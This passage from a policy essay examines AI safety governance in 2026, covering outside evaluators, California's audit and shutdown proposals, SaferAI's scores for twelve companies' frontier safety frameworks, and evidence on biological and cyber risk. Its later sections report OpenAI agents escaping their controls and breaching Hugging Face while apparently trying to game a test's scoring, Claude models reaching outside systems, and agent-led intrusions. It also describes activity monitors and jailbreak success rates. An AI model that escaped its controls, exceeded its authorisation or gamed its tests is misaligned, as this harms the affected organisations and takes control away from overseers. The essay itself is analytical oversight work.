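During 2026 the companies began to offer outsiders more access than the American laws required. In September, as part of a call for slower development, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that companies host outside evaluators with "employee-like access" to check whether the companies were following their safety practices. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. Unlike a tester who gets a finished model a few days before release, such an evaluator could see a model during training and read the internal messages in which staff discussed a worrying result.

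*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes two related plans. OpenAI was backing the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that would make embedded evaluators compulsory. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry standards body to test advanced models before release, an idea Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed in July. He had in mind something like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that supervises American stockbrokers.

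The federal government preferred a voluntary agreement. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord has no legal force, so a company that ignores it risks only embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

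METR published an independent investigation of how OpenAI's agents behaved during the Hugging Face attack about six weeks after it happened. This was more informative than a company's account of its own accident, but it came after the harm. Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its Risk Reports only in narrow circumstances. In November, two months after the promises about embedded evaluators, Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that much of the testing still took place inside the companies.

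Access alone also gives evaluators little power. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find a model's flaws but can't make a company fix them. She wants common measurement standards, a way to tell the right outsiders about failed checks, and a requirement that companies fix the problems evaluators find.

### Vague promises and narrow audits

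A law that makes companies follow their own plans gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company promises to release a model only if expert testers get past its filters in fewer than 1 in 100 attempts, and another promises only "appropriate safeguards". If both release models whose filters testers get past in 3 of 100 attempts, the first company has broken the law and the second probably hasn't.

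Anthropic's response to SB 53 suggests that this danger is real. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner, with risk levels but no binding safeguards attached to them. The state can therefore enforce the vaguer document, while Anthropic can freely change its more detailed policy.

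Karnofsky's argument against premature commitments offers a defence, since a company that can't foresee which safeguards will make sense in two years can reasonably keep its guesses out of a document that carries fines. SB 53 also covers the detailed policy to some extent, because it forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. Anthropic can lawfully weaken its Responsible Scaling Policy, but it may not lie about following it. Even so, Anthropic has promised least in the document that the law enforces most firmly.

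Bigger fines would not solve this problem. Gallagher calls $1 million a feeble deterrent for a company like Anthropic, whose revenue was then approaching $20 billion a year, or more than $1 million every half hour. But if companies can choose their own wording, a $100 million fine would give them even more reason to keep it vague.

Outside audits have a similar limitation. Gallagher argues that an auditor who checks whether Anthropic followed its compliance framework will probably find that it did, because the framework is easy to follow. The auditor can confirm that the company ran the tests it promised and that the right people signed the decision, but this doesn't show whether those tests would reveal a dangerous model. Anthropic warned in November that tests built on single prompts can mislead, since a model that refuses a harmful request at first may comply after several follow-up questions.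 An auditor who only confirmed that a company ran such tests would be certifying a weak result.

Auditing the procedure still has some value. An audit would have caught xAI's breach of its honesty rule before release, and an auditor with authority to interpret OpenAI's framework could have settled the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex. But someone also has to decide whether the rules are good enough.

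In the United States, an independent board of experts, rather than the companies themselves, writes the accounting rules that auditors hold companies to. A federal regulator supervises the board. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed an equivalent for AI. The government would decide what results it wanted, and licensed private bodies would compete to develop ways of achieving and checking them.

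California has started to build part of this system. In 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. In November a panel that included Hadfield advised the state to go further by setting baseline standards for every company and requiring independent testing throughout training, development and release, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The state could also limit the use of AI to design its successors. Under these proposals, companies would no longer choose all the rules by which auditors judge them.

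The panel also discussed auditors' incentives. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that they will be invited back. If companies can choose their auditors, the strictest may lose business. The panel suggested that state officials could instead assign auditors to companies and revoke the licence of any auditor that lacked independence or expertise.

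Whoever writes baseline standards faces the evidence dilemma again. Ball has argued that SB 53 is arguably better for prescribing so little, since AI changes too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. His argument is strongest against rules that require a particular safeguard. A standard could instead specify the evidence a company must produce, for example by giving a licensed tester two weeks to attack a model's filters and requiring the company to publish the success rate. That rule would still work even if the filters changed completely. It would not settle how high a success rate is too high, which depends on a risk tolerance that neither the companies nor California has yet expressed as a number.

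The most forceful recommendation would let officials shut down a model in an emergency. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they could do so if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. The order would take effect immediately, though the company could challenge it in court. The state has no such power today, and all of the November recommendations need legislation to become binding.

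A shutdown order would also depend on someone noticing the danger in time. The California Attorney General cites OpenAI's statement that it learned it had lost control of its agents only days later, when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

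## Is the missing detail unavoidable, and does revision supply it?

Defenders of the current safety plans say the plans lack detail because nobody yet knows what the detail should be. The twelve published frameworks help test this claim, because the companies wrote them between 2023 and 2025 with much the same research available. If one company has already made a commitment, the others can't easily claim that the field is too young for it. If the defenders are right, the plans should also become more detailed as the companies learn, which anyone can check by comparing old and new versions.

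### How SaferAI scored the plans

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, made the first of these comparisons for the non-profit SaferAI. Their study appeared in December 2025, and they revised it in March 2026. They took established practices from high-risk industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, adapted them to AI, and turned them into 65 criteria weighted by importance. The criteria fall into four areas, which count equally towards a company's overall score:

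- Risk identification is about how a company finds dangers, including ones not on its list, and works out how each could lead to harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation is about its risk tolerance, its thresholds, and whether it will stop if its safeguards fall short.
- Risk treatment is about the safeguards themselves, the evidence that they work, and monitoring after release.
- Risk governance is about who makes the decisions, who can challenge them, and who checks that the company follows its plan.

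A company scored 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the subject, 50% if it set out a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary commitment. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, two more reviewed them, and the study gives reasons for all 780.

| Company | Risk governance | Risk treatment | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Overall |
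|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
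| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| Peer ceiling | 75% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 54% |

The scores run from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. On their own, they don't show that the companies could have done better. Stelling and colleagues chose an aspirational standard, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Many of the plans were also very new. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found in *International AI Safety Report* that the number of companies with a framework had more than doubled that year.

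The study also measures something narrower than safety. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a commitment was present, so a company could get credit for having a threshold even if it was too high to catch a dangerous model. Because they didn't score what companies do in practice, the study may underrate a company that does more than it promises, and it overrates one that breaks its promises, as xAI did with its honesty rule. The focus on written commitments helps explain why Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, which also considered things like safety research, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

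Two of the top three scores also need caveats. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, not the third version, which has no general promise to pause. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, the Emirati company in third place.

### What the companies could copy from each other

The bottom row of the table is better evidence of whether the gaps are avoidable. It shows the "peer ceiling", which is the score an imaginary company would get if it adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion.

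Suppose there are two companies and three equally weighted criteria. Company A scores 75, 10 and 25, and company B scores 25, 50 and 10, so their averages are about 37 and 28. A third company that simply copied the better commitment on each criterion would score 75, 50 and 25. Its average of 50 is the peer ceiling, which is higher than either company's own average.

For the twelve real companies, the ceiling is 54%, three times the median. The gap varies a great deal between areas, and Stelling and colleagues suggest an explanation. Banks, airlines and nuclear operators have long had board risk committees, risk officers and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt them now. This fits the results in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median only 20%. In risk analysis, the ceiling is 39% and the median 17%. Even the best companies do badly there, perhaps because good methods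 for measuring the risk of frontier AI don't exist yet. The gap in governance therefore looks like a failure to adopt known practices, while much of the gap in risk analysis may remain until someone develops those methods.

A company with the median score in governance is 80 points short of full marks and would gain 55 of them, about 70%, by copying its peers. In risk analysis, the median company would gain only 22 of its 83 missing points this way, about a quarter. The leaders also have less to copy, and Anthropic would gain 20 of the 66 points it lacks overall. So the field's youth is a better excuse for Anthropic's plan than for Google DeepMind's score of 12% in governance.

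Some companies have made fairly ordinary governance commitments. G42 has a governance board whose members include its general counsel and its head of technology risk, and it promises yearly outside audits of whether it follows its framework. OpenAI's board can reverse management's decisions. NVIDIA says it holds regular safety drills. A company can appoint an auditor without knowing what its future models will be able to do, yet seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and eight scored zero on having an executive in charge of risk.

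The figure of 54% may be somewhat too high. Companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) had the best score on 16 of the 65 criteria, and they may promise more because they are less likely to have to deliver. A company can easily promise to stop at a threshold its models never approach. Scoring mistakes in a company's favor can also raise the figure. If all twelve companies deserve 25% on some criterion and the scorers mistakenly give one of them 50%, the ceiling on that criterion doubles. But these problems are unlikely to explain the 55-point gap in governance, and on the other 49 criteria a leading developer did at least as well as anyone else.

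The ceiling can also be too low, because it includes only commitments that at least one company has already made. All twelve companies scored zero on a commitment to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. That promise would take no new science, but its absence lowers the ceiling just as an unsolved technical problem would. Some of the gaps that seem to require invention may therefore exist because all the companies are reluctant to commit.

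### Unknown dangers, acceptable risk and loss of control

Stelling and colleagues found three subjects on which almost every plan was weak, and the excuse of a young field works differently for each.

Nine companies scored zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified, and the other three scored at most 10%. No company can promise to find every unknown danger, but it can promise to look. In open-ended red teaming, testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model without a fixed list of what they expect to find. Anthropic described doing this in 2022, before any company had a safety framework, so the method was available when the companies wrote their plans. In its first framework, in 2023, OpenAI set up a "dedicated workstream" for adding new kinds of risk and admitted that its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". Its 2025 framework no longer included the commitment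 to this workstream.

Cohere's safety plan leaves out the danger of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves, on the grounds that studies of it are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". Cohere may be right that its own models pose little such risk, but the weakness of the research is not evidence for that.

Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance. A measurable limit needs a level of harm and the highest probability of that harm the company would accept, and some companies have given only the level of harm. xAI sets it at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Estimating the probability of such harm is very hard and may well need new methods. Choosing the highest acceptable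 probability is a matter of judgment, and a company could do it today, although it could fairly reply that a limit is of little use until someone can tell whether a model exceeds it.

That reply is less convincing for safeguards, because the companies already measure how often some safeguards fail. Bengio and colleagues collected developers' own figures on prompt injection, in which an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The success rate had been falling, but attackers with ten tries still succeeded about half the time. None of the twelve frameworks sets a firm limit on such a rate, such as requiring that jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time. In 2025, a 1% limit on prompt injection would probably have forced a company to hold back its models, and a 50% limit would have looked careless, so the wish to avoid embarrassment may explain the missing limits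 as well as ignorance does.

There is a more respectable explanation too. A failure rate in a test may say little about real attackers, who adapt. Bengio and colleagues say there are important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world. They attribute the gaps partly to the pace at which companies develop and release models, which leaves little time to test safeguards under realistic conditions. To that extent, the companies are helping to keep the field immature. (Malcolm Murray of SaferAI worked on both reports, so they are not fully independent of each other.)

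OpenAI has shown that a precise threshold is possible even in a speculative area. One of its thresholds for AI that improves AI is met when a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and that pace lasts for several months. But eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on giving any numerical thresholds.

The defenders' explanation is most convincing for loss of control. The median score for safeguards against it was 6%, and the highest was OpenAI's 30%. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" that a model that might pose this risk was safe, but gave no plan for doing so. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". OpenAI listed what it would want to show, for instance that the model can't carry out tasks autonomously, but didn't explain how it would show this.

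Safety-critical industries have long used structured arguments known as safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). AI companies can borrow this format, but an aircraft maker supports its safety case with evidence from a long history of flight and failure. OpenAI attributes the difficulty of matching that rigour to the "emergent complexity" that comes with each new level of AI ability. No AI company had comparable evidence in 2025, so none could have copied it from a competitor.

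### "May consider" and "as appropriate"

Companies often name a sensible action without promising to take it, and missing methods don't explain that kind of vagueness. Stelling and colleagues found phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to decisions as important as pausing development. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable". OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, "including accepting residual risks".

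In a hypothetical safety plan, a company could write "If a model passes this threshold, we may consider a pause as appropriate" or "If a model passes this threshold, we will stop training until the board has reviewed the evidence." The second commitment takes no more scientific knowledge to write than the first, but the company has to accept that the review might come at a bad time.

The companies write down details that an older field has already worked out. The best score for protecting models against theft was 74%, compared with 40% for preventing misuse. Amazon, which earned the 74%, spent nearly three pages on security and named the encryption standards it uses. Security engineers had settled those standards long before anyone needed to protect a frontier model. This is good evidence for the defenders' view that some detail will come once the field matures.

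### What xAI and Google DeepMind changed

Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them. xAI replaced its February 2025 draft in August, and Google DeepMind replaced version 2 with version 3 in September. The table shows the changes that lowered their scores.

| Company and subject | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: outside testing of safeguards | A commitment to tests by outside red teams | No such commitment; xAI "may also provide" outside testers with unredacted publications |
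| xAI: contacting law enforcement | xAI would do so "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| xAI: wording of promises | "would" | "may" |
| Google DeepMind: monitoring after release | Draws on misuse incidents, further tests, monitoring statistics and new threat models | "post-market monitoring" |
| Google DeepMind: safety cases | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind: biological and similar weapons | Mentions "dual-use scientific protocols" and a "self-replicating CBRN agent" | "uplift in reference scenarios" |
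| Google DeepMind: cyberattacks | Two thresholds with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Google DeepMind: automated AI research | Substantial acceleration, such as a doubling, from 2020–2024 rates | Substantial acceleration "from historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind: who decides | Names three councils | "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind: competitors | No provision | Small added risk relative to competitors can help justify a release |

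xAI also removed specific capability thresholds that had been in its draft. Between the two versions it had released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack ability, according to AI Lab Watch figures that Stelling and colleagues cite. xAI was entitled to change a draft, but it dropped the thresholds shortly after building a model that passed them, which is the situation a threshold is for.

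A list of changes that lowered the scores can't show whether the new plans were worse overall, and both had strengths. xAI's August text set out five concrete steps someone might take to design a biological or chemical weapon with AI, which Stelling and colleagues call the best published example of such an analysis. It also contained the numerical honesty limit that xAI broke a week later. Version 3 of Google DeepMind's plan was the only one of the twelve to cover weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research, and the company explained why each threshold required its level of security. The next version, from April 2026, was better overall, according to the independent commentary on it.

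### When looser wording reflects learning

Some of these revisions may be improvements. A model could explain every protocol on a list without helping anyone build a weapon, or it could help a great deal through a route the list omits. Testing whether it helps people in a realistic scenario measures the danger more directly. And if Google DeepMind found that it could not reliably tell its two levels of cyberattack ability apart, a single threshold is better than two with an arbitrary line between them. Anthropic's early revisions include similar cases, such as dropping a fixed safety margin because the science could not support a precise number.

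The change to "historical rates" is harder to judge. Suppose AI research advanced at a speed of 1 from 2020 to 2024 and reaches 1.5 by 2026 with AI's help. Under the old text, a doubling meant a speed of 2. If Google DeepMind later counts 2026 as part of history, a doubling from the most recent rate would mean a speed of 3, and the threshold would rise without an announcement. Google DeepMind may have had a good reason to drop its figure, which is difficult to measure, but it could have kept the dates.

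Other changes don't look like scientific learning. No discovery about AI would lead a company to stop naming the councils that make its decisions, and if the councils had changed, it could have named the new ones. xAI's change from "immediately" to "may" is similar. Lawyers tend to dislike firm promises, so legal caution could explain it, but that caution benefits xAI and gives the public no information about what is safe.

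Outsiders usually have to guess at these motives, because xAI and Google DeepMind gave no clear justification for the weaker wording, according to Stelling and colleagues. The study contrasts this with the extensive public reasoning that came with Anthropic's third version, which readers could assess and many rejected. A company may also tighten its internal practice while loosening its public text. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers were harsher, accusing four leading companies of "moving the goalposts", as WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported.

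How much the vagueness matters depends on what the plans are for. Stelling and colleagues think that flexible wording may suit a document for helping a company's staff experiment and learn. But it is a serious defect in a document meant to let regulators and the public hold the company to account. The companies wrote their early plans voluntarily and could reasonably treat them as working papers. A working paper is no longer enough now that California can fine a company for breaking its own framework.

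### Clauses about competitors

Google DeepMind's new provision on competitors resembles provisions in other plans, including the second version of Anthropic's. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that OpenAI added a clause in April 2025 that allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. OpenAI said it would do so cautiously. Meta's threshold applies only if a model "would uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of the threats on its list, so a model that only matches a dangerous rival may not count.

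Suppose a company promises filters that stop 99% of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose filters stop only 90%. A competitor clause could let the first company drop to 90% too, which would let ten times as many dangerous requests through its filters. A third company, now with two rivals at 90%, could then use its own clause. The least careful company would have set the standard for the others, even though nobody had learned anything new about filters.

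The companies have a real reason for these clauses. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that fixed thresholds can put a careful company at a disadvantage if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. But progress in research on AI risk won't solve this problem, because it comes from competition. A company could know exactly which safeguards a model needs and still keep a clause that lets it use weaker ones, so the field's early stage doesn't excuse this part of the plans.

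Agreement between the companies might supply the missing detail. Late in 2026, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for common standards so that developers who put safety first don't lose out. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* describes their proposal, under which developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. To help set the thresholds, OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. It also acknowledged that its own pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage. This is only a proposal so far, and OpenAI would benefit if its rivals had to slow down too, but it addresses the reason companies give for wanting a way out of their commitments.

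### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's first revision made its plan both more and less specific. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the levels of dangerous ability to two, High and Critical, and tied each to a duty. It also explained that OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. But OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its other policies. It also created "Research Categories" for several more dangers that it would study but not yet track, including long-range autonomy, models that undermine their safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

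These criteria let OpenAI leave a danger out of its strictest rules because nobody can measure it well, a practice Collman and colleagues objected to at Anthropic. The Hugging Face breach in July 2026 showed why this matters. It involved cyberattack ability, which OpenAI tracked, but the agents also worked for a long time without supervision and escaped the controls around them, abilities that OpenAI had listed as subjects for research.

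The breach also tested whether outsiders could apply the thresholds. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026), a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode said the model appeared to have met the Critical standard for cyberattacks. The founder of the Midas Project agreed, saying "a plain reading of it would say yes". OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions. The first model OpenAI rated Critical was Astra, not the one behind the breach. The threshold was clear enough for outsiders to accuse OpenAI of crossing it, but they could not use it to settle whether OpenAI had.

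OpenAI announced its second revision of the Preparedness Framework on August 18 and does not appear to have published it yet. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that much of the existing text dated from 2023 and that OpenAI's models were now approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised only to "evolve" the framework to bring the company's new safeguards together.

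The new safeguards are far more concrete than anything the framework contains on the subject. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity for every small piece of text it produces, and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If a model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring is compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as OpenAI's earlier Sol model uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. For Astra, it covers all tool use.

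This is the kind of detail critics had asked for, and it came about five weeks after the breach. OpenAI already monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. Constantin reports that it was not monitoring the model that escaped. Extending the system took engineering work and a good deal of computing power, so the gap had more to do with cost and priorities than with unsolved scientific problems. In OpenAI's defence, it may have needed the accident to learn that its priorities were wrong.

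For now, the detail is in blog posts, and OpenAI can change a practice described in a blog post more easily than a commitment in a framework it must legally follow. Even in its November account of the new safety reviews, OpenAI wrote only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its decisions.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet those legal duties and published in May 2026, is weakest on internal models. Its risk procedures apply to released models, but they cover models used internally only "in some cases", where the danger is that a model will get around human oversight. The models that broke into Hugging Face had not been released.

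## How dangerous are current models?

The case for delaying heavier measures starts with the claim that current models cannot cause a catastrophe, or that they add little to what people can already do. A company can support this claim by showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, or by accepting that the model may have it and showing that safeguards keep people from using that ability. During 2026 the leading companies relied increasingly on safeguards, so the claim now depends on how well the safeguards work as well as on what the models can do.

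### Biology: a trial with beginners

Leading models outscore experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. But much laboratory work depends on manual skill, and a written test can't show whether a model helps a beginner acquire it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on this question.

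In a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in the summer of 2025 attempting five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. Most were undergraduates. Each participant worked alone, with a goal for each task but no instructions. Seventy-seven of them, chosen at random, could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 had only the internet. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

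The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). One more success in the group with models would have made the rates almost identical, so the difference is no evidence that models made people worse at the tasks.

The trial is also weak evidence that models made no difference. Hong and colleagues designed it expecting about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. So few people in either group did that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If access to models had doubled the odds of success, a trial with these completion rates would have detected the difference only about 36% of the time.

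Hong and colleagues afterwards combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that a beginner with a model is 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20 out of 100 beginners would complete a task using only the internet, then about 28 would complete it with a model at the central estimate, with an interval from about 15 to 52. The result is therefore consistent with a model slightly hindering beginners, having no effect, or more than doubling the number who succeed.

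People with models did better on some other measures. 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of people without models, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and people with models became less convinced over the weeks that the models were useful.

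The trial therefore supports the defenders on one point. Even with unfiltered models, practical skill was still a serious obstacle for a beginner in 2025. The real task would be harder in some ways, because an attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not. It might be easier in other ways, since an attacker could have some training, work with other people, or have more practice at using models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

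The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board. The funders had no authority over the design. The researchers registered their main measure before the participants started, but after the study they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure. They made the change before they learned who had used models, so they could not have known which group it would favour.

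### Why the tests don't settle the biological risk

The trial helps explain Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity". The company's models now pass most quick biological tests, but a model can pass them without being able to guide a beginner to a weapon. The natural next step is to watch people try in a laboratory. Anthropic supported a large trial of this kind but found the results ambiguous too, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.

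OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 while participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues were still working. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the last session. By November the tested models were several generations old, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagship models within ten days of one another, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). A larger trial would give a more precise answer but would probably take longer. Halving the width of an interval generally takes four times as many participants, which here would mean more than 600.

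Anthropic dealt with the ambiguity in September 2026 by treating its newest models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons. It took precautions against that danger. It judged that the models had not reached CB-2, its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but acknowledged some uncertainty.

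The difference between those judgments is small. In June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but it placed the model below CB-2. Both statements can be true, because a model could speed up a skilled team's work without making a catastrophic new weapon possible. Mowshowitz, who often criticises Anthropic, agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the models it released in November are still below CB-2.

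Once a company assumes that a model can help with known weapons, public safety depends on the company's filters. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a personal security blog, says that Anthropic disclosed a gap in one of its chemical and biological classifiers that it had missed for eleven months. According to the commentary, Anthropic then took a less favourable view of the risk from known weapons, but still rated it no higher than "low".

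The evidence on biology does not settle whether current models pose only a limited risk. The evidence about beginners using mid-2025 models is fairly good, but the trial behind it did not examine how much a model helps a trained biologist. No public trial of similar quality seems to have tested 2026 models.

### Cyberattacks

Cyberattacks take place on computers, so tests of cyber abilities can be much more realistic. The companies' statements about cyber risk are also less ambiguous. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that people could misuse the model's cyber abilities to cause serious damage if it had no safeguards. OpenAI first gave a model its "High" cyber rating in February, and it rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" in September.

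OpenAI's rating describes what Astra can do with the right tools, before taking safeguards into account, so it doesn't mean that every user can launch such an attack. Anthropic limits access to such capabilities by selling one underlying model in two forms. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use Fable, which has strong cyber and biology safeguards, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer.

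Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2 on 1,829 software flaws that researchers had already published, and the model found 89.6% of them. Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards turned off, found 81.3%. These scores may overstate the models' ability to find new flaws, because their training data may have included descriptions of some of the published ones.

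Mozilla's experience with its Firefox browser is more informative. Its engineers had worked with Anthropic all year to fix Firefox using successive Claude models, and each round left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Even so, a Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many bugs as the version before it. This is good for Firefox users but more worrying for people who depend on software that hasn't had a year of such repairs, because an attacker with a similar model could find the same kinds of flaws in it.

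In early use, Fable 5.2's filters also blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than its predecessor's, and Anthropic says they are just as robust. If so, the requests they no longer block come mostly from honest users. Such requests are hard to identify in cybersecurity, because a defender looking for a flaw to repair may ask for the same thing as an attacker looking for a way in.

Criminals are already using AI. Help Net Security's *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent* (2026) cites Google's threat researchers, who found attackers automating more of their work, including searching for weak points and collecting passwords. In the Spanish case, which the country's data protection authority announced in September, an agent reportedly logged into a company's network, found a way to alter personal records, and took invoice data. The authority warned that its information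 came from the victim's notification and that one case does not establish a trend.

Newer reports describe similar incidents. In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) described an AI agent that tried to obtain login details for the cloud systems of Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity blocked it, but related attacks obtained login details at two other companies. In October, Abdullahi's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (2026) reported that agents had reached some of Anthropic's systems through an outside supplier's software.

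These intrusions are serious for the companies involved but far smaller than the harms in the safety frameworks, such as the hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI uses to define severe harm. The Spanish authority said AI was making familiar techniques faster and more adaptable, and a human criminal might have stolen the same invoices without it. The lack of a disaster so far could mean that such attacks remain difficult even with a good model, that the filters work, that defenders have repaired the most important systems in time, or that the most dangerous groups have been slow to adopt AI.

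The evidence on cyberattacks therefore weakens the claim that current models cannot do serious harm, a claim OpenAI and Anthropic no longer make about their best models. The evidence is consistent with the narrower claim that safeguards and repairs have kept the damage small.

### Models that act outside their limits

The best-known incidents of 2026 involved no criminals. METR investigated the July breach at Hugging Face and found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test of hacking ability was scored. The agents used means that OpenAI had not authorised, but they were trying to succeed at the test, which does not resemble a rebellion.

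At about the same time, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations during its own cybersecurity tests. According to Help Net Security, someone had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the open internet. Anthropic said that the tests went back to April and that a malicious software package published by one model ran on 15 systems.

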